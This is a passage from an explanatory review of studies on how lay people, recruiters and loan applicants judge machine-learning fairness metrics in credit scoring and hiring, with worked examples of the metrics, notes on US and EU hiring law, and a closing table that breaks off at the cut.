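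Brown and colleagues worked with an agency, which limited what was open for discussion but meant their findings could influence its plans. Stapleton and colleagues could question everything, but they acknowledge that agencies have no reason to listen to them. They think researchers need allies who can put pressure on an agency from outside. In St. Paul, Minnesota, for example, parents and teachers organized and blocked an algorithm that would have assessed which children were at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

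## Credit scoring: applicants choose, negotiate and write their own metrics

Loans are an easier subject for a study than child protection, because most people expect to apply for credit and a favourable prediction gives them something they want. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 and then another 1,800 American Mechanical Turk workers how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants who had each requested all of it. The applicants differed only in repayment rate (70% and 40%, for example) and, in the larger survey, race. Participants generally rated a split in proportion to the repayment rates (about $31,800 and $18,200 for that pair) as fairer than an equal split or giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate. When the rates were far apart (90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%), participants in the larger survey rated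 giving everything to the stronger applicant as fairer than an equal split, but only if that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action. They had linked the splits to published definitions of fairness, but an equal split can satisfy more than one definition, and they note that they tested people's views of the outcomes, not of the definitions.

Later researchers showed people the metrics themselves. A group from the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, has published three linked studies of people with no training in AI. In the first, participants ranked metrics and negotiated over them. In the second, they matched metrics to features, and in the third they wrote their own criteria. All three used the German Credit data, the same 1,000 loan records that Verma and Rubin used. The model was a logistic regression, which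 multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of good credit. It classified 76% of test applicants correctly.

### Ranking eight metrics

In the first study, *EARN Fairness* (Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate), Luo and colleagues met 18 people individually for an hour each and explained six group metrics and two individual ones. Their interface, like Cheng and colleagues' child welfare interface, let people look at single cases as well as totals. For each group metric, it gave a plain-language definition, a bar chart of the gap between groups, and a diagram of all the applicants, sorted into coloured blocks to show whom the formula counted. Participants could overrule a prediction or a recorded credit rating and watch the metrics change. They could compare applicants by age (under 25 or not), gender and foreign-worker status. For conditional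 statistical parity, the interface offered job, savings, employment and credit history as legitimate features.

Each participant then ranked three metrics.

| Metric | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 15 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 8 |
| Consistency | 5 | 10 |
| Equalized odds | 1 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 7 |
| Predictive equality (equal false positive rates) | 0 | 3 |
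| Outcome test (predictive parity) | 0 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 2 |

The first column adds up to 20 because two people put counterfactual fairness and consistency in joint first place. One of them also named three metrics for the remaining places and said the choice should depend on how many applicants had good credit.

Participants who liked conditional statistical parity mostly wanted to compare people in similar circumstances. One thought that mixing managers with people in other jobs would introduce a different kind of discrimination. Supporters of consistency also wanted to compare similar people, but as individuals. One said that seeing how the model treated people like her would help her understand her own result. Five participants worried that nobody could define similarity objectively. Three therefore found counterfactual fairness more convincing, because it compares an applicant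 only with another version of the same applicant.

The most serious objection to conditional statistical parity came from P17, the only one of the 18 participants to raise it. She pointed out that age influences credit history and employment, so it isn't fair to divide applicants by those features and then compare age groups. The same problem arises in the worked example, where the bank passed because it treated a permanent job as a legitimate factor.

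Demographic parity ranked low here, but the online respondents in Srivastava and colleagues' study mostly made choices that matched it. Those respondents saw only each person's race, gender and outcome, so they could not consider jobs or savings. The loan participants could look at twenty features. People may prefer demographic parity when they know nothing else about the groups, and drop it once they can compare people in similar circumstances, though neither study tested this directly.

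### Negotiating in teams

Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar rankings so that each team would have something to negotiate. One person missed the team session. Every member had to approve the result, and the researchers stayed out of the discussion.

The members of Team 1 voted to compare subgroups, such as young women, rather than single groups. They dropped the three least popular metrics, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. A supporter of counterfactual fairness objected that group metrics could favour one of two applicants with the same income because of his group. A supporter of conditional statistical parity thought that individual fairness was the selfish choice and that society needed fairness between groups. The team settled on conditional statistical parity for subgroups as the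 main test, with counterfactual fairness as a second check when an applicant complained.

Each member of Team 2 defended a top-three list, but nobody changed their mind. The team then tried to vote on a joint list, which also failed because they required a unanimous result. P17 broke the deadlock by suggesting conditional statistical parity first and an individual metric afterwards. One member wanted both individual metrics, so the team included both.

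Two people dominated Team 3's discussion, which was closer to a debate. One argued that the bank should first make sure that age, gender and foreign-worker status didn't affect the prediction, and only then consider employment and other qualifications. The others accepted this order, so the team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity for subgroups second, with age and gender as the minimum set of attributes.

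All three teams therefore agreed on a hybrid of subgroup and individual metrics. This shows that people without technical training can agree on metrics in an hour, whereas many earlier surveys found only disagreement. But the unanimity rule made a hybrid likely. When every member can block the result, the easiest solution is to include everyone's favourite. The teams didn't have to give anything up, because nobody asked them to choose between a model that met the subgroup metrics and one that met the individual metrics. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics can conflict when a developer tries to optimize them.

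The agreements also left out some of the reasons behind them. P17 proposed a metric that she had criticized when alone with the researcher, and her team's agreement doesn't mention her objection about age and credit history. A bank that received only the final list of metrics wouldn't learn about it. Such a list would also leave out part of Team 1's second check. The team wanted someone to review a decision when an applicant complained, which requires staff and a right of appeal as well as a metric.

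### Deciding which features need protection

In the first study, the interface listed age, gender and foreign-worker status as the features to protect. For their second study, reported in *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let participants choose the features. They recruited 30 people and analysed the answers of 26. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants selected and ranked the features on which they didn't want the model to discriminate, chose a metric for each, and said how much unfairness they would accept. They could also describe a metric of their own.

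On average they chose about six of the twenty features. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 chose the number of dependents and 10 the purpose of the loan. One called the use of telephone records "just nonsense". Others thought a bank shouldn't judge what people want to spend money on, or penalize them for looking after relatives. Nobody selected the amount of the loan, but a lender that followed every participant's list would have some restriction on the other 19 inputs.

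Protecting a feature like this may reduce a model's accuracy more than protecting gender would. If changing an applicant's telephone entry or loan purpose must never change a decision, the model can't use such features, and some of them may help to predict repayment. The researchers didn't measure how accurate a model would be if it met a participant's demands, so participants couldn't take any loss of accuracy into account.

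Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. For foreign workers, the most common choice was equalized odds, because it covers applicants with both good and bad credit. For dependents, it was conditional statistical parity, because participants wanted to compare people with similar salaries or savings. For age and telephone, it was counterfactual fairness. Each of these patterns rests on three to six people.

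The participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric:

| Metric | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Custom metric | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Predictive equality | 2 |
| Outcome test | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that people want custom metrics, but the full list of answers makes this look less general. Ten people account for the 28 custom pairs, and one of them produced eight by applying the same combination of three metrics to every feature. Single participants also account for eight of the equal opportunity pairs and eight of the consistency pairs. The table counts each participant once for every feature they care about.

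Nearly all the custom metrics combined existing ones, most often counterfactual fairness with equal opportunity. Two people asked for equal opportunity together with the true negative rate, the share of people with bad credit whom the model correctly identifies. If they wanted that rate to be equal across groups, their metric was the same as equalized odds, which was already on the list, because groups with equal true negative rates also have equal false positive rates.

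### Criteria written by participants

In the third study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) first asked 18 people what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them cards explaining the same eight metrics and helped them use a prototype to try to turn their ideas into criteria a computer could check. Participants could apply an existing metric, combine several, assemble a new formula from menus, or set rules for the features the model used. If the prototype couldn't express an idea, the participant described or sketched it and a researcher wrote the code during the session.

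The 18 people wrote 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| Existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 |
| Combination of existing outcome metrics | 8 | 6 |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| Procedural rule | 18 | 12 |

Thirteen of the 15 criteria that used existing metrics departed from normal practice by applying a metric to an attribute that the law doesn't protect. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a favourable prediction as people in other jobs with good credit. Demographic parity, which nobody had chosen in the second study, appeared here in combination with other metrics. One person wanted a model to satisfy demographic parity for gender and also to give the same prediction if an applicant's gender changed.

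One of the new outcome metrics compares foreign workers ($F=1$) with other applicants ($F=0$). It covers only people with bad credit who asked for a loan with a duration $D$ of up to 24 months:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0,\, D\le 24,\, F=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0,\, D\le 24,\, F=0)$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ is a prediction of good credit and $Y=0$ is a record of bad credit. Without the condition on $D$, this is predictive equality for foreign workers. The participant limited it to short loans, a restriction that none of the eight metrics includes. Luo and colleagues describe the limit as one year in their text, but their formula uses 24 months. In a real audit, this mismatch would change which applicants the criterion covers.

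Three of the six new outcome metrics don't compare groups. Each uses the false negative rate, here the share of people with good credit whom the model wrongly labels as having bad credit. Data scientists have long used this rate, but Luo and colleagues count it as new because participants arrived at it without seeing it on the cards. People in Harrison and colleagues' bail survey had a similar concern. They thought a model could treat races equally and still be unfair because it made too many mistakes.

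The largest category was procedural. Ten of its 18 criteria said that the model shouldn't receive certain features at all, usually because participants considered them irrelevant to repayment. The others set rules for how much each feature could matter. One participant's criterion, with $w$ for a feature's weight in the model, was:

$$w_{\text{history}}\neq 0,\quad w_{\text{savings}}\neq 0,\quad w_{\text{gender}}=0,\quad w_{\text{age}}=0,\quad w_{\text{history}}>w_f \ \text{ for every other feature } f$$

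In words, the model should use credit history and savings, give credit history the most weight, and ignore gender and age. Most people would understand that sentence without knowing statistics, which is an advantage over equalized odds.

The formula is a less reliable version of the same idea because a weight depends on the unit of measurement. If a programmer records savings in thousands of marks instead of single marks, the weight on savings becomes a thousand times larger, and credit history could lose its first place even though every prediction stays the same. The comparison makes sense only if the programmer has put all the features on a common scale, and it should probably ignore whether a weight is positive or negative. More complex models have no single weight for each feature, so an auditor would have to estimate its importance another way.

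Another problem is that the formula requires all five conditions, but the prototype scored a procedural criterion by the share of rules the model followed. If each condition counts as one rule, a model that used gender and met the other four would score 80%. The prototype would then label it fair for someone who had set a tolerance of 25%, though a person who wrote $w_{\text{gender}}=0$ would be very unlikely to agree.

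### How much unfairness people accept

Participants in all three studies set thresholds. In the first, they accepted, on average, a gap of 9.3 percentage points between groups and 13.0 points between subgroups. For the two individual metrics, they wanted, on average, a score of at least 92.4%. The group thresholds ranged from 0 to 30 points, and only two of the 18 people chose the same set of three numbers. Most thought that a perfectly fair model was impossible. Four set a looser threshold for subgroups because that comparison took more features into account. Chance also produces larger gaps in smaller groups, which is a statistical reason for a looser threshold, but participants didn't mention it.

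In the second study, participants set a threshold for each pair of feature and metric, and these thresholds were stricter. The average was 6.0% for counterfactual fairness by age, for example, and 3.2% for equalized odds by foreign-worker status. Luo and colleagues contrast these numbers with the 10% or 20% deviations that AI experts often allow, and conclude that the public has higher expectations.

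That comparison is shaky because the 20% comes from the four-fifths rule, which limits the ratio between two groups' rates, whereas participants who chose a group metric limited the difference. If a bank approves 80% of one group, the rule allows it to approve as few as 64% of the other, a gap of 16 points. If it approves only 10% of the first group, the rule allows a gap of just 2 points, which is stricter than most participants were. The meaning of a 5% deviation also depends on the metric. For equal opportunity it is a gap between two groups' rates, and for counterfactual fairness it is the share of applicants whose prediction changes with the attribute. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for different metrics may not be comparable.

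Small groups make strict thresholds hard to apply. In the second study, the interface showed participants how many of the 200 test applicants the model rated as good credit, by gender and length of employment:

| Length of employment | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4 years | 74 of 81 (91.4%) | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 2.0 points |
| 1 to 4 years | 33 of 41 (80.5%) | 16 of 20 (80.0%) | 0.5 points |
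| Less than 1 year or unemployed | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 16 of 20 (80.0%) | 6.1 points |
| All applicants | 124 of 145 (85.5%) | 46 of 55 (83.6%) | 1.9 points |

Men do slightly better overall, but women do better within two of the three employment bands, and the rates are almost the same in the other. The totals favour men because 56% of the men have been employed for more than four years, compared with 27% of the women. Which group appears to be ahead therefore depends on whether we use conditional statistical parity or demographic parity. Someone who thinks that women's shorter employment itself results from unfair treatment has a reason to look at the last row.

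If a participant accepts a gap of up to 5 points in each band, the model fails because of the 6.1-point gap in the lowest band. If it had rejected one more woman in that band, the rate for women there would have been 75%, the gap would have shrunk to 1.1 points, and the model would have passed. A bank can't learn much about its model from a threshold that depends on the result for a single applicant. In the third study, participants could define very specific groups, and some of these had no members. The researchers filled the empty groups with artificial applicants generated from patterns in the real data. This gave participants an immediate answer, but the answer partly reflected the generator's assumptions.

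### What changing a single attribute can't detect

Counterfactual fairness was among the most popular metrics in the first two studies, so it matters what the researchers actually measured. In the third study, the formula takes each applicant's record, changes the protected attribute, leaves everything else as it was, and counts how often the prediction stays the same:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_i,a_i)=\hat{y}(x_i,a_i')\}$$

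Here $x_i$ stands for an applicant's other features, $a_i$ for the real attribute and $a_i'$ for the changed one. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. Luo and colleagues used the same formula in both studies.

This is weaker than the causal definition of counterfactual fairness, which also requires changing everything the attribute affects. According to *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the idea, a model is guaranteed to meet that definition if it uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't influence, directly or through other features.

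In a small example of the difference, a bank's model ignores whether applicants are foreign workers and approves everyone who has lived at the same address for at least four years. The table covers 120 applicants, all with skilled jobs.

| Skilled workers | Other applicants | Foreign workers |
|---|---|---|
| Four years or more at the address (approved) | 70 | 4 |
| Less than four years (refused) | 30 | 16 |
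| Approval rate | 70% | 20% |
| Decisions that change when foreign-worker status changes | 0 | 0 |

The model scores 100% on the attribute-switching test, as any model that satisfies unawareness must, because it does not use the attribute as an input. Yet among people with the same kind of job, it approves 70% of one group and 20% of the other, so it fails conditional statistical parity by 50 percentage points.

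Some participants noticed the problem. In the second study, one objected to using length of residence because it would discriminate against immigrants. In the first, a participant saw that there was still a difference between age groups even though changing someone's age barely affected the predictions, since the model gave the protected attributes almost no weight. She concluded that the metric wasn't much use in practice, which was true of the version that the interface calculated.

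It is less clear what the metric's supporters wanted. One liked it because everything else about the applicant stayed the same, which describes the attribute-switching version. P17 liked it because she thought age, gender and foreign-worker status should have no effect on the decision at all. She also objected that age influences credit history, so she may have wanted the stricter version, which the interface could not measure.

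The two versions can lead to very different lending. If a model uses only features that gender doesn't influence, and nothing else links those features to gender, its predictions are statistically independent of gender, so men and women get loans at the same rate. The strict version of counterfactual fairness then implies demographic parity, the metric that nobody ranked first. A bank could cite applicants' preference for counterfactual fairness to justify either a model that merely leaves out gender as an input or one that approves men and women equally often.

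The teams' hybrid is stronger than the attribute-switching test alone, because the model in the example fails conditional statistical parity, but only if the bank compares people by job. If the bank lists length of residence as a legitimate feature, it compares long-term residents with one another and recent arrivals with one another. The model approves every long-term resident and no recent arrivals, whether or not they are foreign workers, so the gap within each group is zero. The model then passes both parts of the hybrid and still approves foreign workers far less often. The choice of legitimate features can therefore matter more than the choice of metric, and in the first study the researchers had made most of that choice in advance.

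### Samples, stakes and menus

The studies are too small to show what loan applicants in general prefer. Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first and six ranked counterfactual fairness first, so one person changing their mind could have reversed the order. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, but even if 15% of all applicants did, a random sample of 18 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. The samples also weren't random. The researchers recruited locally, partly through university channels, and the average age in the first study was 28. All but one of those 18 participants had a degree, as did all but one of the 26 in the second study. People with little schooling may have different views of a model that scores them on their job and savings.

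The participants were not applying for loans. The researchers call them decision subjects because anyone may one day apply for credit, and 11 of the 26 people in the second study had already done so. The researchers deliberately didn't tell participants in that study how the model would rate them, since people tend to see a system as fairer when it favours them. This removes one source of bias, but it also means that no participant experienced being refused by the model.

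Participants lost nothing by setting strict thresholds, but a lender that has to close a gap may approve more people who will default, refuse more people who would repay, or charge everyone more. In the first study, only one participant discussed the possible trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and he accepted gaps of 17 points between groups and 32 between subgroups, much more than the average. His answers alone can't show that others would have relaxed their demands if they had considered the trade-off. A follow-up study could test this by showing participants how each threshold changes the number of loans and defaults.

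The way the researchers presented the metrics may also have influenced the answers. In the second study, the page for conditional statistical parity introduced it with a reason for choosing it, written in the first person as if the participant already agreed. The researchers also used feedback from lay people in earlier studies to describe each metric's strengths and limitations, so those people's opinions could have affected later participants. In the third study, people saw cards showing the eight metrics after describing their own idea of fairness but before writing any criteria. Luo and colleagues told them that the cards were only examples, and report that people in a pilot didn't seem to be influenced. Still, 23 of the 47 criteria consist entirely of metrics from the cards. Without a comparison group that never saw the cards, we can't tell how many of those criteria people would have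 written anyway.

Some evidence suggests that participants weren't just choosing from the options they were given. The prototype in the third study had no option for removing a feature from the model, yet participants wrote ten criteria that required removing one. In the second study, four participants had similarly thought a fair model was one that used the right information to judge whether someone could afford a loan. Luo and colleagues excluded those four from the analysis, along with parts of three other people's answers, because these answers concerned the model's inputs instead of its outcomes. This made the remaining answers easier to compare. But once the researchers accepted such answers, 12 of 18 people gave at least one procedural rule, so a study that offers only outcome metrics probably misses something many applicants care about.

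## Hiring: whether people understand the metrics they are asked to judge

The loan participants chose metrics and set thresholds after hearing an explanation, but a choice is hard to interpret if the person misunderstood the metric. Researchers who study hiring have tested people's understanding more directly. One fairness metric also already has a legal role in hiring.

### The four-fifths rule and the law

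The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the employer must then conduct a formal validation study to show that the selection procedure is job-related.

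The ratio is unreliable when few people apply. Suppose 20 men and 5 women apply for a job and the firm interviews 12 of them. The last column shows how likely each result would be if the firm chose the 12 at random.

| Women interviewed | Men interviewed | Women's rate | Men's rate | Lower rate divided by higher | Chance in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0% | 60% | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 11 | 20% | 55% | 0.36 | 16% |
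| 2 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 36% |
| 3 | 9 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 32% |
| 4 | 8 | 80% | 40% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5 | 7 | 100% | 35% | 0.35 | 1% |

Only one of the six results passes, so a firm that ignored sex would still fail about 64% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and interviews, it would fail about 15% of the time. Under the Guidelines, a low ratio may therefore not count if it is based on small numbers and the difference isn't statistically significant.

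The legal basis of this test is now in dispute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group even unintentionally. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that these provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets and applies them. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the provisions as enforceable.

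The EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could still apply the Guidelines, and Title VII stays in force unless Congress or the courts change it. Employers could therefore still face lawsuits over unequal selection rates, but with less official guidance on how large a gap matters.

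New York City has enforced its own law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on such a tool needs an independent audit no more than a year old and must publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can still comply.

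The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and requires human oversight, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for hiring tools to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Both American tests compare only selection rates, so they are versions of demographic parity, which few of the loan participants wanted. Employers, like banks, often lack the data to calculate equal opportunity. In *It's the most fair thing to do* (Sarkar and Liem, 2024), hiring professionals in the Netherlands said they cannot follow applicants after rejecting them. European privacy law also stops them from keeping applicants' data without consent.

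### Testing comprehension

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha, Schumann and colleagues ran two online surveys with samples that roughly matched the US census on education and ethnicity. They presented each metric as a rule for a manager to follow and didn't mention algorithms.

In the first survey, 147 people read about demographic parity. In the hiring version, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. For one question, participants had to say whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The correct answer is no, because if half the applicants are women but seven of the ten best are men, a manager with ten offers has to pass over two of those men.

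Participants answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. Someone who guessed would get about four right, because seven of the questions had only two possible answers. People who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1. But 57 people, almost four in ten, said they had used their own ideas of fairness, alone or together with the rule, and they averaged fewer than five. Saha and colleagues found that these people mostly did so because they hadn't understood the rule, not because they disliked it. If the same thing happens in surveys about preferences, many respondents may be rating their own idea of fairness instead of the metric.

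In the second survey, each of 349 people saw one of four hiring rules, chosen at random.

| Rule | What must be equal for men and women | Questions kept | Score compared with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get offers | 7 | |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unqualified candidates who get offers | 7 | 5 points lower |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | 8 | 8 points lower |
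| Equal false negative rates | Share of qualified candidates who get no offer | 4 | 11 points lower |

The average score was 53%. Only the rule on false negative rates was clearly harder than demographic parity after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Even that result is not very reliable, because they had dropped questions whose answers didn't fit with the others. People who saw different rules therefore effectively took different tests, and the test for this rule had only four questions.

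Wording may explain part of the difficulty. Several participants couldn't see why qualified candidates weren't getting jobs in the first place. A manager could instead say that equal shares of qualified men and women should get an offer. This is the usual definition of equal opportunity, and it is equivalent to requiring that equal shares get no offer. Sarkar and Liem explained equal opportunity in positive terms, and all their participants said they understood it.

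Education made a larger difference than the choice of rule. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Saha and colleagues find this troubling because people with less education may have the most to lose from biased software and will have a harder time objecting to a metric they can't follow.

People who disagreed with the rule in the first survey also understood it better, averaging 7.0 correct answers compared with 5.5 among those who agreed. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may notice what it sacrifices. Inattentive people may also tend to click "agree". The link was much weaker in the second survey, where the correlation between understanding a rule and liking it was −0.11. That is too weak to conclude that a popular metric gets its support from people who misunderstand it.

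Sasaki and colleagues excluded respondents who failed their comprehension test. This makes the stated preferences more meaningful, but if education helps people pass, the results overrepresent the views of educated people.

### Hiring professionals on five rules

Sarkar and Liem interviewed 17 people in the Netherlands who work on recruitment or diversity, for about 75 minutes each. The interviewers explained five fairness rules for choosing which candidates go on to the next round, without saying that the rules came from research on algorithms. After discussing each rule, participants rated how well they understood it, how fair it was, and whether it would improve the balance of men and women.

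All the participants understood demographic parity but disagreed about whether it was fair. In the example, 70 men and 30 women apply and the company selects 30% of each group, or 21 men and 9 women. Some objected that the company should look for the best people and ignore gender at this stage. Others objected that the rule left women in the minority and wanted a higher selection rate for them. An employer could not satisfy both groups by explaining the rule better.

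Most participants rated equal opportunity low for fairness. The formula compares people who are truly qualified, but nobody could know who they were, so Sarkar and Liem treated the people an earlier committee had selected as the qualified ones. Participants asked why that committee had chosen them and worried about copying its bias. They were objecting to the label, as critics of the hospital software and COMPAS had done, so their ratings are weak evidence of how they would judge equal opportunity with a label they trusted.

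Calibration confused most of them. They couldn't see where the scores came from, and several called the rule illogical.

The two individual rules (the same decision for similar applicants, and counterfactual fairness for gender) did better. Nearly everyone understood them and most rated them as fair, but many doubted that a company could use them. A recruiter with 23 years of experience said of treating similar applicants alike, "It's the most fair thing to do, but it doesn't make any sense." Participants said that no two applicants are really the same. One gave the example of a man and a woman who had each published 16 papers since finishing their doctorates. If the woman had taken maternity leave twice, she had been more productive in the time she had.

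Participants could also recognize a rule as fair and still expect it to do little for diversity. If few women apply, a company that treats each applicant impartially will still have a mostly male workforce. Researchers who ask only which metric is fairest would miss this judgement about diversity, which may determine whether a company adopts the metric.

The study is too small to show how common these views are, and the understanding scores are participants' own ratings.

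### A dashboard for job seekers and HR staff

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, compared how well people thought they understood a fairness tool with how well they actually understood it. The researchers built FairAware, a dashboard that displays possible biases in software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They designed it with human resources (HR) staff and tested it online with 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. The data described 10,000 artificial candidates, with biases by age, gender and language that the researchers had deliberately added.

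The dashboard showed four metrics for each group: the gap between its suggestion rate and the average, its impact ratio with the 0.8 threshold, consistency, and a "what-if" test that switched the protected attribute. It combined these into an overall fairness score, and users could change the weight of each metric. After a tutorial, participants had three tasks:

- Choose an attribute, such as age, and name the group with the most bias.
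- Set the weights to match their own idea of fairness.
- Find another attribute that might have contributed to the bias, and explain how they knew.

In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, mostly naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). Of the remaining 14, eight gave answers that were too vague, four named the wrong group, one named a metric and one didn't know. The task required little understanding of the metrics, because the dashboard marked bad values with traffic-light colours. The right answer could also depend on the user, since changing the weights changed each group's overall score.

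The median score on a test of understanding was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. The test included open questions, so people couldn't do well by guessing. But 72% of the points involved the overall score, and only 16% explicitly concerned the metrics' definitions. The low results therefore show that people struggled with this dashboard, but we can't infer from them how many understood a particular metric, such as the impact ratio.

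Participants judged their own understanding poorly. Their confidence correlated at only 0.26 with their test scores, but at 0.51 with how familiar they already were with fairness metrics. That familiarity had no clear relationship with the test scores. HR employees did no better than job seekers. Younger people and those who spent longer on the first task were more likely to get it right, but understanding of the metrics made no significant difference.

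The researchers had built a diagram for the third task showing how the attributes influence one another, but only ten people used it. Seven people called the diagram the most helpful part of the dashboard, although only two of them had used it for the task and two others misread it in the test. Fourteen people found the page for setting weights the most helpful, some because moving the sliders showed them how the score worked, while 11 found it the least helpful, generally because they hadn't yet absorbed the metrics.

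Even specialists can get these metrics the wrong way round. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues say a user might mistakenly think that a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair. By their own definition, the user would be right, because the ratios that indicate a problem are those below 0.8.

They recommend short comprehension checks inside such tools, and suggest giving people who pass more weight in group decisions. The checks are a good idea, and could send people back to an explanation before they answer. The weighting is harder to defend, because Saha and colleagues' results suggest that it would give graduates more influence over the metric. Someone who can't interpret an impact ratio may still know that an employer rejected her because of a gap in her work history, and that she took the time off to care for a parent.

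### What employees, recruiters and companies want

People who understand a metric may still disagree about what it should do. *Designing Fair AI in Human Resource Management*, by Park, Ahn and colleagues, reports on workshops about software that evaluates staff, with 24 employees, 6 employers, 11 HR managers and 9 experts on AI or business. Participants attended alone or in small groups, and a moderator told them what others had said.

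Employees mainly wanted a fair process and credit for their work. HR managers and employers saw fairness as a way to help the company grow, and one manager said he had never evaluated workers with fairness as the aim. Experts doubted that anyone could maximize something as subjective as fairness, and wanted a goal they could measure.

The groups also disagreed about what data to collect and use. The experts explained that a model may predict better if it uses gender or ethnicity, and that tracking workers more closely would give it more data. Nine managers and employers suggested using sensitive information for purposes such as predicting who would leave. Most employees objected strongly, and one said he would rather have an inaccurate and unfair evaluation than let the firm track him. The groups did agree that HR staff should be able to correct the software and that firms should get informed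 consent, and they supported outside audits, but none of these proposals is a fairness metric. Many of these people never had to argue with one another directly, which makes their agreement less impressive.

Kaya and Bogers (2025) tried to translate such needs into metrics in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*. They studied Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal and employs one of the two researchers. Its software suggests candidates from a database of more than 160,000 CVs, and recruiters decide whom to contact. The researchers interviewed 10 recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, 9 job seekers and 5 representatives of companies that were hiring.

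Most people, when asked what fairness meant, described individual fairness, the idea that anyone with the right qualifications should have the same chance. But many compared groups when asked how they would check a list of 20 candidates. One recruiter said there was a problem if half the pool of suitable people were women and his list had 18 women. These answers don't necessarily conflict. People may hold an individual ideal and still need group totals to see whether a recruiter is following it, because you can rarely tell from a single rejection why it happened.

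Kaya and Bogers matched this kind of check with conditional demographic disparity, a form of conditional statistical parity that compares only qualified candidates. If 25 people qualify and five are women, a shortlist of ten should include about two women. A few job seekers wanted more variety, but only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas. Kaya and Bogers acknowledge that women may have had fewer chances to gain the required experience, the same kind of weakness that one loan participant had noticed in such metrics.

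Some interviewees also wanted fairness for companies, so that small firms would get candidates as good as those famous firms get. Kaya and Bogers suggest measuring this by comparing how many candidates recruiters contact for large and small firms. Other requests had no equivalent among the metrics. Three job seekers said that fairness included feedback or a decent rejection, and others wanted clear job advertisements that didn't waste their time.

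### Fairness in a ranked list

Recruiters at Jobindex work down a ranked list, and one admitted that she or he would get distracted around the twentieth CV. A list can therefore contain the right share of women and still put them where nobody looks. Kaya and Bogers suggest a metric called skew, which compares a group's share of the top $k$ places with its share of the qualified pool:

$$\text{skew}(k)=\ln\frac{\text{group's share of the top } k}{\text{group's share of the qualified pool}}$$

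A skew of 0 means the shares match. If women make up 20% of the pool but hold only one of the top ten places, the skew is $\ln(0.1/0.2)$, or about −0.69.

Correcting a skewed list means moving some people up and others down. *Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react to this, using merit scholarships instead of jobs. The 480 online participants saw eight students' names, grades and group, along with a ranking that gave $8,000 to the first student and $1,000 less to each one after that. The groups were Black and White students in some versions and "purple" and "yellow" students in others. Participants rated the fairness of each ranking. They were told that a committee had produced it, but not that the researchers had used fairness metrics to construct it.

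The study compared two metrics. Attribute rank parity (ARP) looks at every pair of students from different groups and measures how much more often one group comes out ahead. The other metric, NDKL, checks whether each group has its proper share of the top place, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the highest places the most weight. With four White (W) and four Black (B) students, ARP works like this:

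| Ranking | Pairs in which the White student is ahead | ARP (0 is fair) | Money to White students | Money to Black students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
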